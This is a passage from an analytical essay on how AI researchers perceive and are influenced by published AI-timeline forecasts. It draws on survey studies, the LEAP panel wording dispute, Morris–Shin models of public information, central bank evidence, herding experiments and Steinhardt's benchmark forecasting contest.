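People who have no idea what their colleagues think may choose the middle band, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain many of the errors. Someone who knew nothing about their colleagues' views and chose 40–60% every time would look badly wrong about those views on scaling and very well informed about those on AGI.

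But that can't be the whole explanation. Half the respondents thought linguistic structure was necessary, so the middle band was the right answer, yet on average people still guessed too low. They also thought the claim about scaling was more popular than the claim about linguistic structure, when nearly three times as many people agreed with the second. Random guessing wouldn't produce that. People seem instead to have mistaken the loudest view in the field for the most common one.

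The sample is a more serious problem. Respondents predicted the views of all active researchers, but Michael and colleagues could compare the predictions only with the views of those who answered. Of these, 73% were academics, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. If enthusiasts for scaling in industry mostly ignored the survey, true support was higher than 17% and the predictions were less wrong than they look. This can't easily explain the result on neighbouring sciences, though, because 68% of respondents in industry agreed with that statement, well above the predicted 53%.

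Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident missed by 20.9 percentage points on average, while those who were slightly confident missed by 18.5.

Few of these results are pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, where most people hold a view they believe is rare, because the average respondent thought about half the field held the majority view. The closest case is a question about where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, chosen by 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Only 12% of respondents expected that answer to be the most popular, and the most common prediction was more hardware and data.

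The two statements about AGI are the most relevant to timelines, and respondents seem to have judged their colleagues' views on those well. Michael and colleagues say researchers already knew AGI was controversial, and that thanks to the survey "we can know that we know" it. This is a step towards common knowledge among people who have read the paper. However, none of the statements was about when AGI would arrive. The error about scaling may be indirect evidence, since someone who thinks half her field expects existing methods to solve everything probably also thinks the field expects rapid progress. If so, NLP researchers in 2022 overestimated how quickly their colleagues expected the field to progress.

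Michael and colleagues hoped that publishing the results would correct such errors. Their survey can't show whether it did, because they questioned people only once, before anyone had seen the answers. To find out, somebody would have to survey the same population again on the same statements and ask for new predictions. Even respondents who remembered the first results perfectly might not predict much better, because many people may have changed their minds about scaling since 2022. Someone who still believes that 17% of the field accepts the claim could now be as wrong as those who guessed 47% in 2022.

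### Guessing each other's forecasts

In two later studies, people predicted their colleagues' forecasts about whether AI systems will have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it is like to be one. This would be a stranger event than HLMI and harder to recognise, but the questions have the same form as questions about timelines.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a fixed date, and others gave the year by which that probability would reach a fixed level. Both groups then guessed the median answer that AI researchers would give.

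| Question | Actual median | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 | 2074 |

Researchers seemed to misjudge their colleagues badly when asked for a probability but to judge them perfectly when asked for a year. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because a correct median guess means only that the errors on each side balanced. The mean guess was 24 years too late because some people guessed very distant dates. The year 2050 is also an obvious round number to guess. The first result is weak too, because people often say 50% when they don't know. Dreksler and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from the question format or from something peculiar to the topic.

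This contrast means that what researchers learn about their colleagues from a published forecast depends on which figure is published. If Dreksler et al. had announced "25% by 2034" to these researchers, many would have learned that their colleagues were more sceptical than they had thought. The typical researcher would have learned nothing about her colleagues from "50% by 2050", though it describes the same field in the same month.

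Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, questioned a smaller, more specialised group of 67 people with expertise related to digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. In February and March 2025, each participant estimated the probability that digital minds would exist by 2040, then guessed the median estimate in their own field. Participants had a reason to try, because their pay depended partly on how accurate these guesses were.

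| Field | Participants | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other academic fields | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

Philosophers and other academics guessed their colleagues' views very accurately. Digital-minds researchers were fairly accurate, and their error was small enough to be due to chance. The AI experts' guesses about each other were clearly too low. The forecasters guessed twice the true figure, but there were only seven of them, too few to conclude much.

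The accurate guesses may be partly luck. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. People in most fields seem to have had roughly the same number in mind for what experts think, and their guesses were accurate when their field's median happened to be close to it.

Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the underestimates. Participants may have thought they had insights that their colleagues lacked. Social pressure may keep people from admitting that they expect digital minds soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is, a mild form of pluralistic ignorance. Or participants may have pictured their whole profession, while the people who answered were those who took digital minds unusually seriously. The last explanation seems at least as likely as the others, and if it is right, the AI experts may have understood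 their profession quite well.

The researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' study overestimated the probabilities their colleagues gave, while the AI experts in Caviola and Saad's study underestimated them. AI researchers can evidently misjudge each other's forecasts, but these results don't show in which direction they would misjudge forecasts of HLMI. The organisers of a timelines survey could easily find out by also asking respondents to guess the median forecast.

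Economists are also commonly thought to be sceptical about AI, and people in the industry bullish. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this on its LEAP panel by comparing the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts in pairs, one question at a time. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, reports statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The stereotype therefore seems to be mostly wrong for this panel. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at the five leading AI companies FRI listed, so the stereotype could still be right about those companies. FRI also didn't ask panelists what they thought the other professions would forecast, so the result doesn't show whether they believed the stereotype.

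### The dispute over a panel's 23%

FRI first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The question had asked them to forecast what share of panelists would later choose that scenario, not how likely they thought it was.

Bouchard compared this with an election forecast. A forecaster who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote might put the candidate's chance of winning at 70% or 90%, depending on how sure she is about the vote share.

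The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the numbers and found that FRI had mixed up three quantities: the probability of rapid progress, the probability that the panel as a whole will pick "rapid", and the share of panelists who will pick it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and would mistake slower progress for it 20% of the time. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" should then be

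0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

A panelist's best forecast of the share of panelists who will choose a scenario can differ from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. FRI scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If FRI scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would be 10%. Probably few panelists did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, after reading more than three pages of scenarios.

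Bouchard also objected to the slowest scenario, in which AI systems can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have robots that load the dishwasher. She thought that offering this as the minimum would push people towards expecting more progress. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to FRI, replied that panelists were to choose the best match, so one who expected less progress could still choose "slow". One of the report's authors added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true.

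FRI asked forecasters how the panel would vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and forecasts can be scored against a vote even if nobody can settle the question. Ezra Karger of FRI gave the example of a stubborn panelist called Bob, who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is worth little, but his prediction of what his colleagues will say may still be useful, and FRI can reward him if it is accurate.

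That is a good argument for including such a question, but it doesn't justify reading the answers as probabilities. As titotal pointed out, someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress has an even chance of happening and the panel will judge it correctly, or may think the panelists will vote at random whatever happens. He suggested asking people directly for their own probabilities, even though nobody could score the answers, and asking about the panel separately.

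FRI had corrected the wording by early December 2025, about three weeks after the announcement. Karger said the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal agreed that it didn't undermine the report as a whole, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, which made this one's result an obvious figure to quote.

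New wording can't fix the answers if panelists misunderstood the question, and at least one did. David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel, was also among the readers whom the announcement misled about what the experts believed. He had cited the result to Bouchard as a reason to change her mind about AGI, but later admitted that he had misread the question and largely withdrew the advice.

### Whether correcting the error changes behaviour

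Correcting researchers' misjudgements of each other, if they have any, might not change what they do. The best-known evidence that such corrections can change behaviour comes from a very different setting. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where custom required a woman to have the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, before she took a job. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, the sample was 500 men, and under 15% of women there participated in the labour market in 2017 (*The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*).

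The vast majority of the men privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed with them. This is close to a textbook case of pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn and colleagues then told a randomly chosen group of the men the true level of support. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, which was costly to them. Four months later, according to Bursztyn and colleagues' 2018 working paper, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, telling women the true level of support also changed the jobs they chose.

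The men who got the information were chosen at random, so differences in their views or families can't easily explain the result. The experiment also suggests that a correction can work without becoming common knowledge, since only some of the men received it and they had no reason to think everyone in their neighbourhood had heard it too. That would be encouraging for public records, because few published forecasts reach a whole field.

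The experiment's implications for AI researchers are less clear. The men already approved of women working, and they learned that other men would be unlikely to think badly of them for acting on that view. A researcher who privately expects HLMI by 2035, and discovers that most of her colleagues do too, may likewise start to say so in talks or choose a research topic that makes sense only on that timeline. But she would still expect HLMI by 2035, so an anonymous survey would show no change even if what researchers said in public had changed completely.

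A researcher who learns that her colleagues expect high-level machine intelligence much later than she does would change her own timeline only if she treated their opinions as evidence about AI. She has to ask whether they know something she doesn't. A Saudi husband didn't need to ask this about other men, because their approval mattered to him whether or not they were right.

Misperceptions may also differ considerably between related questions. The abstract for *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a seminar on a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, reports that the students also underestimated support for women working. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. If misperceptions can differ this much between related questions, NLP researchers' errors in 2022 about their peers' views on scaling are weak evidence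 of what AI researchers now believe about each other's timelines.

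## How much a published forecast should count, and the cost of relying on it

The third premise in the argument for public prediction records is that readers give weight to published forecasts and are right to do so. How much weight a forecast deserves depends on how reliable it is compared with what the reader already knows. But a reader who follows a published forecast can make her own estimate more accurate while making a survey of her field less accurate.

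### Combining a private estimate with a public one

Suppose Ana estimates from unreleased results at her laboratory that HLMI will arrive in 2030. Her evidence is a private signal because nobody else has seen it. A forecasting group then publishes an estimate of 2040, which is a public signal if all her colleagues see it and know that the others have seen it too. Economists measure a signal's reliability by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The precision of the public forecast is a, and the precision of Ana's private estimate is b.

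If the two errors are independent and Ana puts a weight of w on the public forecast, the error of her combined estimate has a variance of

w²/a + (1 − w)²/b

which is lowest when

w = a/(a + b)

Bayes' rule gives the same weight if the errors follow normal curves and Ana had no opinion before she saw either signal.

When the two estimates are equally precise, each gets half the weight and Ana ends up at 2035. If each typically misses by ten years (the standard deviation of its errors), the combined estimate typically misses by about seven. If the public forecast typically missed by only five years instead, it would get 80% of the weight and Ana would move to 2038. If it missed by twenty, it would get 20% and she would move only to 2032.

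Nobody knows a or b for AI timelines. An economist can compare years of inflation forecasts with actual inflation, but HLMI hasn't arrived, so Ana has to guess how good each estimate is. Timelines are also lopsided, since HLMI can't arrive in the past but could take centuries. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who has a reputation for short timelines, has given an 80% range for superintelligence that runs from 2027 to 2195. A single typical error doesn't describe such a lopsided forecast well. Ana should still usually move part of the way towards a forecast that contains information she lacks, but rarely all the way.

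A large survey can look far more precise than it is. Researchers read the same papers and use the same models, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents. If each typically missed by ten years and their errors were independent, the average of their answers would typically miss by about ten weeks. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors were 0.5, the average would typically miss by about seven years, about the same as the average of two independent forecasters.

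Ana's errors may overlap with the survey's in the same way. Suppose her estimate and the survey's are equally precise, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both rest largely on the same benchmark scores. She should still move her estimate to 2035, but her typical error falls only from 10 years to 9.5, because the survey adds little evidence she didn't already have.

### Saying what other people say

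Ana may also care what her colleagues say. If she plans her research around 2035 and everyone else in her field plans around 2040, she may struggle to find collaborators or sympathetic reviewers. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people in this position. It borrows John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose.

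Everyone in the model sees the public signal and one private signal, then announces a number. They lose points for being far from the truth and for being far from everyone else. The strength of the wish to match others is r, which lies between 0 and 1. Ana's best announcement is

(1 − r) × (the year she believes) + r × (the average year she expects others to announce)

To work out what others will announce, she has to think about what they believe. She can't see their private estimates, but her best guess at the average of those estimates is her own best guess at the truth, 2035. She therefore expects the average colleague to combine 2035 with the public 2040 and believe 2037.5. By the same reasoning, she thinks her colleagues expect the average belief to be 2038.75. Each further level of belief about belief is closer to 2040, because the public forecast is the only evidence she can be sure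 that everyone has seen. When all these levels are added up, the public forecast gets a weight of

a/(a + b(1 − r))

If the signals are equally precise and r is 0.5, this is two-thirds, and Ana announces about 2036.7. At an r of 0.75 she would announce 2038, and at 0.9 about 2039.

Ana's private timeline stays at 2035 throughout. Her wish to match others changes only what she says and does, such as which projects she starts. Someone could estimate r by asking researchers for their timelines anonymously and comparing the answers with what the same people say under their own names.

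Researchers can also use the forecast to infer what their colleagues believe only if it is common knowledge. If Ana suspects that half her colleagues have never seen the 2040 figure, she can infer less from it about what they will say, and she has less reason to lean towards it.

### When a better public forecast does harm

Morris and Shin wanted to know whether people's announcements would be closer to the truth if the public signal became more precise. When the public signal is all that anyone has, they always are. When people also have private signals, a small improvement in the public signal makes the announcements worse on average if

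a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

A better public forecast contains more information, but people also give it more weight, and those who want to match each other were already giving it too much. The right-hand side is positive only when r is above 0.5, which means that people care more about matching each other than about being right.

Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but disputed what Morris and Shin seemed to have shown. The right-hand side peaks at 1/8, when r is 0.75. So making the public signal more precise can do harm only if that signal is less than one-eighth as precise as one person's private signal. The table gives the typical error of an announcement in that worst case, assuming private estimates are typically off by ten years.

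| Precision of the public forecast, compared with a private estimate | Typical miss of the public forecast | Typical miss if people announce what they believe | Typical miss if r is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | None | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| One-eighth | 28 years | 9.4 years | 11.5 years |
| One-half | 14 years | 8.2 years | 10.0 years |
| Equal | 10 years | 7.1 years | 8.2 years |

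With r at 0.75, a public forecast is worse than none if it is less than half as precise as a private estimate, and better than none above that. In general, the threshold is 2r − 1 times the private precision. This is always less than the private precision itself, so, as Svensson added, a public forecast as precise as a private one always helps.

Svensson thought central banks were well past these thresholds, because they spend far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster does. But researchers at BNP Paribas point out that the US Federal Reserve staff's lead over private forecasters has narrowed since the 1990s, and that the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts have been no more accurate than those in a survey of professionals. Equal accuracy is still enough for Svensson's argument. The argument probably applies to AI timelines too, since few researchers can have private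 evidence eight times as precise as a survey of the whole field. The most likely exceptions are people inside AI companies who have seen systems that nobody outside has.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a rejoinder under the same title, accepted Svensson's conclusions but made two points that matter more for AI. First, the threshold of 2r − 1 approaches 1, which means equal precision, when people care about little except matching each other. Second, the original model assumed that public and private errors were independent, which fails when a flawed conventional wisdom has taken hold. In their example, with two people and an r of 0.5, a central bank can publish either of two estimates. One has half the error variance of the other but shares some of its errors with what people already believe. People's announcements are further from the truth if the bank publishes this more precise estimate (the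 variance of their errors is 0.39, against 0.35). By this reasoning, a forecast from outsiders with unusual evidence could be more useful to AI researchers than a somewhat more accurate survey of AI researchers.

The model also assumes that one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so agreement has no value to the group. This understates the value of agreement in a laboratory whose members have to plan together. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that other economists have reached different conclusions by treating disagreement itself as a harm.

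### Accurate individuals and inaccurate averages

Relying on a public forecast also has a simpler drawback, which arises even if no one cares about matching. Suppose 100 researchers each have an independent private estimate that typically misses by ten years, and all of them see a public forecast that is equally accurate.

| What everyone reports | Typical miss of one researcher | Typical miss of the average |
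|---|---|---|
| Only their private estimate | 10.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Their best combined estimate | 7.1 years | 5.0 years |
| The same, but with a wish to match others (r = 0.5) | 7.5 years | 6.7 years |

Each researcher does better by using the public forecast, but their average estimate gets five times worse. This happens because, as Morris and Shin explain, private errors tend to cancel out in a large group, while the error in the public signal remains however many people take part. The average would be most accurate if each researcher gave the public forecast a weight of about 1%. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, show more generally that when each person's best action rises and falls with what others do, people respond more to public information and the group's behaviour becomes more volatile.

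Morris and Shin admit that this example is simplistic, because real private errors overlap. If the researchers' private errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of their private estimates would typically miss by about 7.1 years, while the average of their combined estimates would miss by 6.1, provided that the public forecast's error was unrelated to theirs. So following a public forecast makes a field's average less accurate when its members think independently, but can improve it when they already think alike. AI researchers are presumably somewhere in between.

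The shared error can come even from a title. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues began writing *AI 2027*, 2027 was his median. By the time they published it, his median was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because they considered it plausible and rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. But readers who took the title for the team's median would all start from a date one to four years too early.

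### What happens when central banks publish forecasts

The influence of public forecasts is easiest to measure with central banks. They publish forecasts on a schedule, private forecasters publish theirs every month, and the outcomes are known within a year or two. If private forecasters give the central bank's figures weight, their own forecasts should move towards those figures and differ less from each other.

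There is fairly good evidence that published forecasts influence other forecasters' expectations. The economist Ippei Fujiwara reported in 2005 that the Bank of Japan's forecasts influenced those of Japanese professionals, while theirs did not influence the bank's. Jain and Sutherland (2020), in *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?*, describe a 2015 study of five countries by Paul Hubert, who also found that central banks influence private forecasters. Hubert couldn't attribute this to the banks' forecasting performance. Forecasters have good reason to pay attention to a central bank's forecasts even if its record is poor, because the bank sets interest rates and its forecasts hint at what it will do next.

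Findings on disagreement among forecasters are more mixed. Eijffinger, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, in *The role of central bank transparency for guiding private sector forecasts*, studied 12 advanced economies and found that professionals disagreed considerably less when central banks announced a numerical inflation target or published inflation and output forecasts. Each further increase in openness had a smaller effect, and disagreement among the general public did not change. But *Inflation Targeting and Private Sector Forecasts*, which covers 15 countries over 20 years, reports no convincing evidence that adopting an inflation target narrows the spread of private inflation forecasts.

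Jain and Sutherland have the most detailed data. They went through more than 2,400 releases published from 1990 to 2017 by central banks in 23 economies, and recorded which kinds of forecast each bank published in each quarter. They compared these records with monthly surveys of private forecasters, about 17 per country for inflation and 11 for interest rates. They looked at each economy before and after a change in what its central bank published, allowing for shocks that hit every economy in the same quarter. They measured disagreement by the gap between the top and bottom tenths of the private forecasts.

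| What the central bank published | What private forecasters were predicting | Change in their disagreement | Change in the error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation forecasts | Short-term interest rate, 3 months ahead | −18% | −24% |
| Interest-rate forecasts | Short-term interest rate, 3 months ahead | +23% | −1% |
| Unemployment forecasts | Short-term interest rate, 3 months ahead | +16% | +57% |
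| Inflation forecasts | Inflation, current year | −13% | −8% |

Of these eight changes, only the 18% fall in disagreement and the 57% rise in error are statistically significant at the 5% level. In the top row, forecasters agreed more and their average probably became more accurate, as supporters of public records would hope. But published inflation forecasts did less for private forecasts of inflation itself. Jain and Sutherland think professionals may use them mainly to guess what the central bank will do with interest rates.

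The second row is the strangest. When a central bank published its expected interest rate, private forecasters seemed to disagree more about that rate, even though the bank was forecasting its own decisions. Before 2006, they disagreed less when a central bank published its forecast, but that result comes mostly from New Zealand, the only country in the sample whose central bank published such forecasts from the 1990s. Forecasters may have lost faith as the published forecasts turned out wrong, or such forecasts may be hard to interpret in a crisis. In a laboratory experiment that Jain and Sutherland describe, published interest-rate forecasts tended to improve people's own forecasts when the simulated economy was fairly stable, but became harder to use when it was volatile.

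Publishing an unemployment forecast seems unlikely to make other people's interest-rate forecasts 57% worse. Central banks choose when to start publishing, and some may do so when the economy is becoming harder to predict. Jain and Sutherland control for market volatility, oil prices and the financial crisis, but this result suggests that some of the difference comes from something other than publication. If so, the encouraging results in the top row are somewhat suspect too.

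Lustenberger and Rossi (2020), in *Does Central Bank Transparency and Communication Affect Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts?*, are more pessimistic. They counted central bankers' speeches in 73 countries between 1998 and 2014, when the total rose from about 150 to nearly 900 a year. More speeches were associated with larger forecast errors and more disagreement among forecasters. Lustenberger and Rossi argue that the speeches were probably not a response to bad news, because central banks announce most of them months in advance. But a bank could still schedule more speeches in a bad year. They suspect that too many members of too many committees were speaking at once, and advise central banks to speak less often.

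In *The Social Value of Information* (2017), the same pair tested Morris and Shin's model on forecasts of interest rates. They found that more precise public information would have helped in half of the countries, and that public information was less precise than private information when central banks were giving guidance about future policy. According to a later version of the analysis, forecasters quickly correct errors in their private information, while errors in public information last until the outcome is known.

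These studies don't all measure the same thing, which may partly explain why their results conflict. Professionals can use a numerical forecast directly, whereas another speech may only add to what they have to interpret. Most plausibly, a specific, regular forecast of something people need to know can reduce disagreement by perhaps a tenth or a fifth, with a weaker and less certain effect on accuracy.

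The effect on AI timelines could easily be smaller. A group that surveys AI researchers has no power over when HLMI arrives, so nobody needs to treat its median as a hint about policy. An AI company that publishes a date for its own next system is much more like a central bank. Professional economists also find out every few months whether they should have relied on a published forecast. Researchers can compare 23 economies that began publishing at different times, but there is only one field of AI, and its new systems and new forecasts tend to appear together.

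### Herding

Herding means moving a stated forecast towards other people's, which leads people to share the same errors. It can happen even when everyone is reasonable. Suppose researchers announce in turn whether HLMI will come before or after 2040, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If a researcher's evidence exactly balances what she has heard, she follows her own. If the first two both say "after", the third should say "after" even if her evidence points to "before", because two signals outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so nobody learns anything from the later announcements. Economists call this a cascade. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

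The group will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, no matter how many researchers take part. If 100 of them voted simultaneously, the majority would almost certainly be right. Announcing a probability or a year would help, because someone who was nearly certain and someone who was only following the first two researchers would both answer "after".

Forecasts can therefore move together because forecasters give more weight to better information, as they should under the formula a/(a + b), so moving together is not evidence of cowardice. *International Evidence on Professional Interest Rates Forecasts* argues that less precise economists follow more precise ones even if they have no strategic reason to.

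In the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy, and paid them for accurate answers. The students worked in groups of twelve and estimated each figure five times. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates, and some saw neither. The estimates of those who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not reliably improve. Sometimes the range of answers shrank so much that the correct figure lay near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident, apparently because they took agreement as a sign that they were right.

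This result is worrying for public records, because researchers could easily converge on a survey median and become more confident in it for no good reason. But the students were guessing facts that most of them didn't know, and they had no arguments or evidence to exchange. A forecast published with its reasoning gives readers more information than eleven numbers alone.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola replied in 2017 with a larger experiment, in which 1,360 people made estimates in groups of 40. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of the same number of other people, and the group's average became more accurate as people revised. Those whose first estimates were furthest from the truth tended to revise the most, which gave the better-informed more influence. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of one central person. Those groups moved towards that person's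 estimate, and whether they improved depended on whether this brought them closer to the truth.

The structure of a group therefore matters more than whether its members see each other's answers. Ten researchers who compare timelines over lunch are like the first kind of group, while a field where everyone has read the same famous forecast is more like the second. The improvement also depends on accurate people revising their answers less than inaccurate people do. That may not hold for AI timelines, because nobody has had feedback on their forecasts. When language researchers guessed their colleagues' views in 2022, their confidence did not predict their accuracy.

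### How AI forecasters try to avoid it

Some people who publish AI timelines adjust their forecasts to avoid a cascade in which people defer to views that were themselves formed by deferring to others. One participant in an online discussion gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. They explained that, for this reason, they usually state probabilities somewhat closer to the view they would hold without deferring to anyone.

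If Ana's private forecast is 2030 and the public forecast is 2040, she might average them and publish 2035. Ben may then average her figure with the public forecast and get 2037.5, which gives the public forecast three-quarters of the weight when it deserved half. If Ana publishes 2030 instead, Ben gets 2035, but someone who only wants her best forecast gets the wrong one, because she believes 2035. She can avoid both problems by publishing both numbers and labeling them.

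The same forecaster admitted that their own view was hard to separate from other people's, because it had come partly from talking to many people. Deferring to others made their median later but also raised the probability they gave to very early dates, because some of the people they respected expected AI research to be automated sooner than the forecaster did.

Scoring makes the problem slightly worse. On a platform that shows the crowd's forecast, a forecaster can often get a good Brier score by staying close to it, without adding any new information. Metaculus therefore hides its crowd forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest answers don't anchor the later ones. This protects the first forecasts, which may be the only independent ones a question gets. It does little for the platform's best-known questions about AGI, which opened years ago. Anyone who answers one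 of those today can see the crowd's forecast first, and has probably already read about it elsewhere.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far we have assumed that forecasts can't affect when HLMI arrives. But some forecasts do affect what they predict. Moore's law is probably the most famous example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry, and later an international group, turned the trend into a roadmap that set out what each generation of chips would need and when.

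The roadmap was useful because no company could keep the trend going alone. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, new chemicals and new test equipment, all from different suppliers, and none of these is much use until the others are ready. These suppliers had a high r because a machine that arrived two years early would have nothing to work with. Moore described his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

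The roadmap can explain only part of the trend at most, because the trend had lasted for more than 25 years before the first edition came out. Moore's prediction was public for all that time and may have helped, but ordinary competition could have produced the same result. The roadmap also could not keep chips improving on schedule once that became too difficult and expensive, and the last international edition is dated 2015.

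AI timelines could have similar effects. Investors who expect HLMI by 2030 may pay for larger computing clusters, which may make it arrive sooner. A forecast could also cause itself to be wrong by alarming governments enough that they slow development. Either way, the forecast's score would reflect its influence as well as what the forecaster knew.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten percentage points in a widely read forecast add five points to that chance. A forecaster who publishes 30% will be wrong, because publication raises the chance to 45%. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 60%, because 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60. If she makes many forecasts like this one, about 60% of the events will happen and she will look well calibrated, but half of each event's probability will have come from her forecast. Nobody has shown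 that AI forecasts have effects this large, and most of them surely don't.

A more likely problem is that a record comes to measure its own influence on the people surveyed. Morris and colleagues describe how a central bank watches the economy for guidance, but the better it gets at shaping the market's expectations, the more it sees "merely its own reflection". Similarly, researchers who have read the last survey of timelines may repeat some of its answers in the next one.

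Suppose the last published median was 2050, and researchers' own evidence now points to 2040. If everyone gives the published median half the weight, the next survey's median will be 2045, and the one after that 2042.5. Reported timelines would get shorter with each survey, even though the underlying evidence hadn't changed in those years. The record would have affected researchers' expectations only by making them slower to respond to their own evidence.

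## Scored predictions and whether they changed minds

The fourth premise in the argument for public prediction records is that scoring a forecast makes readers give it more weight. To test this, we need people who wrote down their expectations before and after they saw a score, and there are few of them. The best documented is Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned a set of forecasts in 2021, changed his mind when he read them, and then changed his opinion of forecasters as the results came in.

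### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, to predict AI progress on four benchmarks. For each benchmark, the forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can still classify pictures altered to fool it.

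| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

Steinhardt first changed his mind when the forecasts arrived, long before anyone could score them. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. He wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, called it "a big update", and wrote that he now expected more AI progress over the next four years than he had before.

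No AI system had improved in the meantime, so better systems can't explain the change. This is a very clear case of a public record changing what an AI researcher expects. But nobody had scored the forecasts yet, so it supports the premise that readers give forecasts weight but isn't evidence about the effect of scoring. Steinhardt was also an unusually attentive reader, since he had commissioned the forecasts. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part in the contest, saw the same crowd figures for MATH and MMLU and kept his own forecasts below them. He thought Steinhardt deferred too much to a crowd that anyone could join.

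The crowd was too cautious about MATH. Google published a model that scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected to see three years later. The result happened to come out on the day the question resolved, when the previous best was still about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic about 2022, and a reader who looked only at that year's score could have concluded that they overestimated progress. Their forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been too low.

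Low pay and software limits might explain the forecasters' error. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, so the average forecaster could expect about $20 for each year's question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had another forecast that avoided both problems. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast 2026 MATH scores with no limit on the range. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

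### What the score added

After scoring the first year of forecasts, Steinhardt concluded that the forecasters had done badly, that he would have done worse, and that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done worse still. He then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with a median for MATH slightly above 70%. A year earlier, he had been startled by a forecast of 52% for 2025.

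Most of that second change must have come from Google's model. In his published reasoning, he starts from the model's score and lists ways to improve on it, such as better prompts or more training data, guessing how many points each might add. Anyone who had read Google's results could have reasoned the same way without knowing about the contest. The contest added a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including his own, and an incentive to publish his next ones.

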